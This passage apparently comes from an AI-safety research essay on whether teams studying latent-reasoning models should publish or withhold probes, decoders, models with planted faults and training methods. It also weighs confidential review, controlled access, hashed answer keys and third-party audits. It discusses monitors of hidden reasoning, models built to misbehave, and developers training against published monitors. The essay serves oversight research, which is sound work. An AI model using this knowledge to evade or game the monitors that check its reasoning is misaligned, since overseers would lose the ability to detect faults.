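In August, two researchers from Brown University released a model of the same size that they had trained by following OpenAI's published description. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous, and we can't tell which from this history.

OpenAI withheld the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but published the method, and outsiders with enough computing power caught up in only about six months. A safety team that invented a better way to train latent reasoners would therefore gain little by withholding the model if it published the method.

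OpenAI's first public release of GPT-2 was the smallest version, which Shen, Ramjee, Dilgren and many others later turned into latent reasoners. That release made much of the checking in this field possible.

### Arrangements between secrecy and publication

The simplest compromise is for a team to publish tools it has tested on public models and withhold any new training recipe. Other people can then repeat the tests on Ouro or CODI without learning anything new about how to build a latent reasoner. If the team has also tested one of the tools on a stronger private model, it can publish the catch rate and the number of false alarms. Outsiders couldn't check those figures, but they would have more reason to believe them if they had reproduced the team's public results.

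Confidential review gives a few named outsiders access to the private part. The team has to choose how many to involve, since each extra reviewer makes it more likely that someone finds a mistake and also more likely that someone leaks. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting a particular error and a 95% chance of keeping the secret:

| Number of reviewers | Chance that someone finds the error | Chance that nobody leaks |
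|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

These numbers are invented, and they apply only if reviewers find errors independently. People who trained together and trust each other are likely to miss the same things, so a team that picks only friends will get less from a large panel than the table shows. The team would do better to include at least one person who doubts the tool works. It should also give one reviewer enough computing power to retrain the model, because a reviewer can't tell from a report whether the result will repeat. The team can publish the reviewers' names and verdicts, including any dissent, without publishing the recipe.

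Under controlled access, the model stays on the team's computers and outsiders submit code to run on it. They could try their own monitors, swap thoughts between problems, or end the thinking early, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did, but they couldn't find out whether a second training run would produce the same result. Someone who could download enough of the model's answers and internal vectors might train a copy. The team might therefore return only scores, but that would make it hard for outsiders to notice anything unexpected.

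If researchers delay release, others can still check the work in every way, but later. Security researchers often wait to describe a software flaw until the maker has fixed it. Nobody can fix a training method like that, so a delay helps only if some protection is developed in the meantime, such as a monitor that other researchers are finishing. MIRI pointed out that the longer researchers wait, the less time others have to build on their work, and the more likely someone is to waste effort rediscovering it.

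Delaying publication works better for test questions than for tools. A team can keep a set of planted faults private until developers have finished training their models, then publish it with the results. To prove it didn't change the set in the meantime, the team can publish a hash of the file containing the faults at the start. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the released file, and in practice it won't match if the file has changed.

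The last option is a third-party audit. People called for this after the report on Astra, when outsiders were arguing over claims about Astra's depth that they couldn't verify. The policy writer Dean Ball compared this to people arguing about a listed company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts. He wants legislation that would have independent experts examine architectural decisions and give the government and the public their candid views. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has also called for mandatory safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

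An audit could settle some factual questions without making a design public. For instance, an auditor could calculate Astra's opaque serial depth over a whole response and publish only the number. But auditors need deep access, enough computing power and enough time. The UK AI Security Institute had only a limited period to test Astra.

Auditors also need tools they have reason to trust. A financial auditor applies published accounting standards, which many people have used and criticised. An auditor of a latent reasoner could confirm that a company had run its decoder on every response, but that would mean little if nobody knew how often the decoder's descriptions were false. A company can therefore have its work audited instead of publishing its architecture, but the audit depends on open research into the tools.

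| Arrangement | What it leaks | Finding errors | Replication | Rival explanations | Deciding how far to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools, private recipes | How the tool works | Yes, in the public part | Yes, on public models | Yes, on public models | Well for public models, poorly for private ones |
| Confidential review | Whatever a reviewer passes on | Yes, by a few people | Only if a reviewer retrains the model | A few | From the reviewers' verdicts |
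| Controlled access to weights | The model's behaviour, and more if outsiders can download vectors | Yes, in the tests | Of the tests but not the training | Yes, for that model | Well for that model |
| Delayed release | Everything, later | Late | Late | Late | Poorly until release |
| Third-party audit | Little beyond the auditor's report | Yes, within the audit's scope | Only if the auditor reruns the work | Seldom | From the auditor's report |

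### A probe, a decoder, a misbehaving model and a training method

A team should usually publish a probe. A probe's weights fit one model, and often one version of it, so they are of little use to anyone building a different model. The method for training a probe is generally well known. The main danger is that an engineer could use a probe that detects wrong answers to choose better ones, as Du and colleagues did with their classifier, but engineers already know they can do this.

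The team should publish the probe's failures as well, along with the training examples, a control that sees only the input, and results on unfamiliar tasks. Fatima's controls let readers see that a perfect score meant little. The team might still keep a second probe private, since a developer who trained against the published one would need another way to detect the damage.

Whether to publish a decoder depends on how the team trains it. If the team adds it to a finished model, the decoder is mainly a tool for reading, and the team can publish it with a public model such as Ouro. Outsiders can then check for false descriptions, including fluent ones that the team might have believed. This check matters more for a decoder than for a probe, because people believe a sentence more readily than a score.

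A decoder that shapes the latent reasoner during training is also a training method. Wei and colleagues' decoder, for example, made Coconut more accurate. A team that develops a similar decoder should test whether it improves the reasoner's performance before publishing the method. If it does, the team could publish the finished decoder's error rates and ask reviewers to check the rest confidentially.

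Whether to release the weights of a misbehaving model should depend on its size. Ramjee's model is so small that its weights wouldn't help anyone do anything dangerous, and releasing them lets other people check whether the planted fault is really in the latent thoughts. A model with eight billion parameters that depended on its latent thoughts to solve hard problems would be riskier to release, because anyone with the weights could study how it works, remove the fault and train it further.

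Controlled access seems best for that larger model. The team could plant faults in some copies and not others, give outsiders access to all of them, and ask which copies misbehave and how. Keeping the answers secret during the trial would improve the test, because outsiders who knew them might tune their monitors to find those faults. The team should give the answers to a third party beforehand, or publish a hash of them, so that it can't change them after seeing the guesses. Afterwards, it can publish the faults and every monitor's results while keeping the weights private.

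A new training method is the hardest case. Suppose the team finds a way to train Ouro stably with eight loops. Publishing the method would remove an obstacle for every company, but withholding it would prevent most people from checking any claim about monitors that depends on the resulting model. The team could give the method to one independent group to reproduce, and publish only the monitors' catch rates and that group's verdict.

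Even that would reveal that stable training with eight loops is possible, which might lead a company to look for the method. Conjecture treats this kind of signal as hazardous. Under its policy, staff must not reveal even that the company is interested in a published technique for training networks faster, because this would draw attention to the technique. If the team also keeps the existence of its result secret, it can use the result to guide its own work but not to persuade a developer or regulator. A team whose purpose is to help others monitor latent reasoners would then lose most of its reason to search for such a method.
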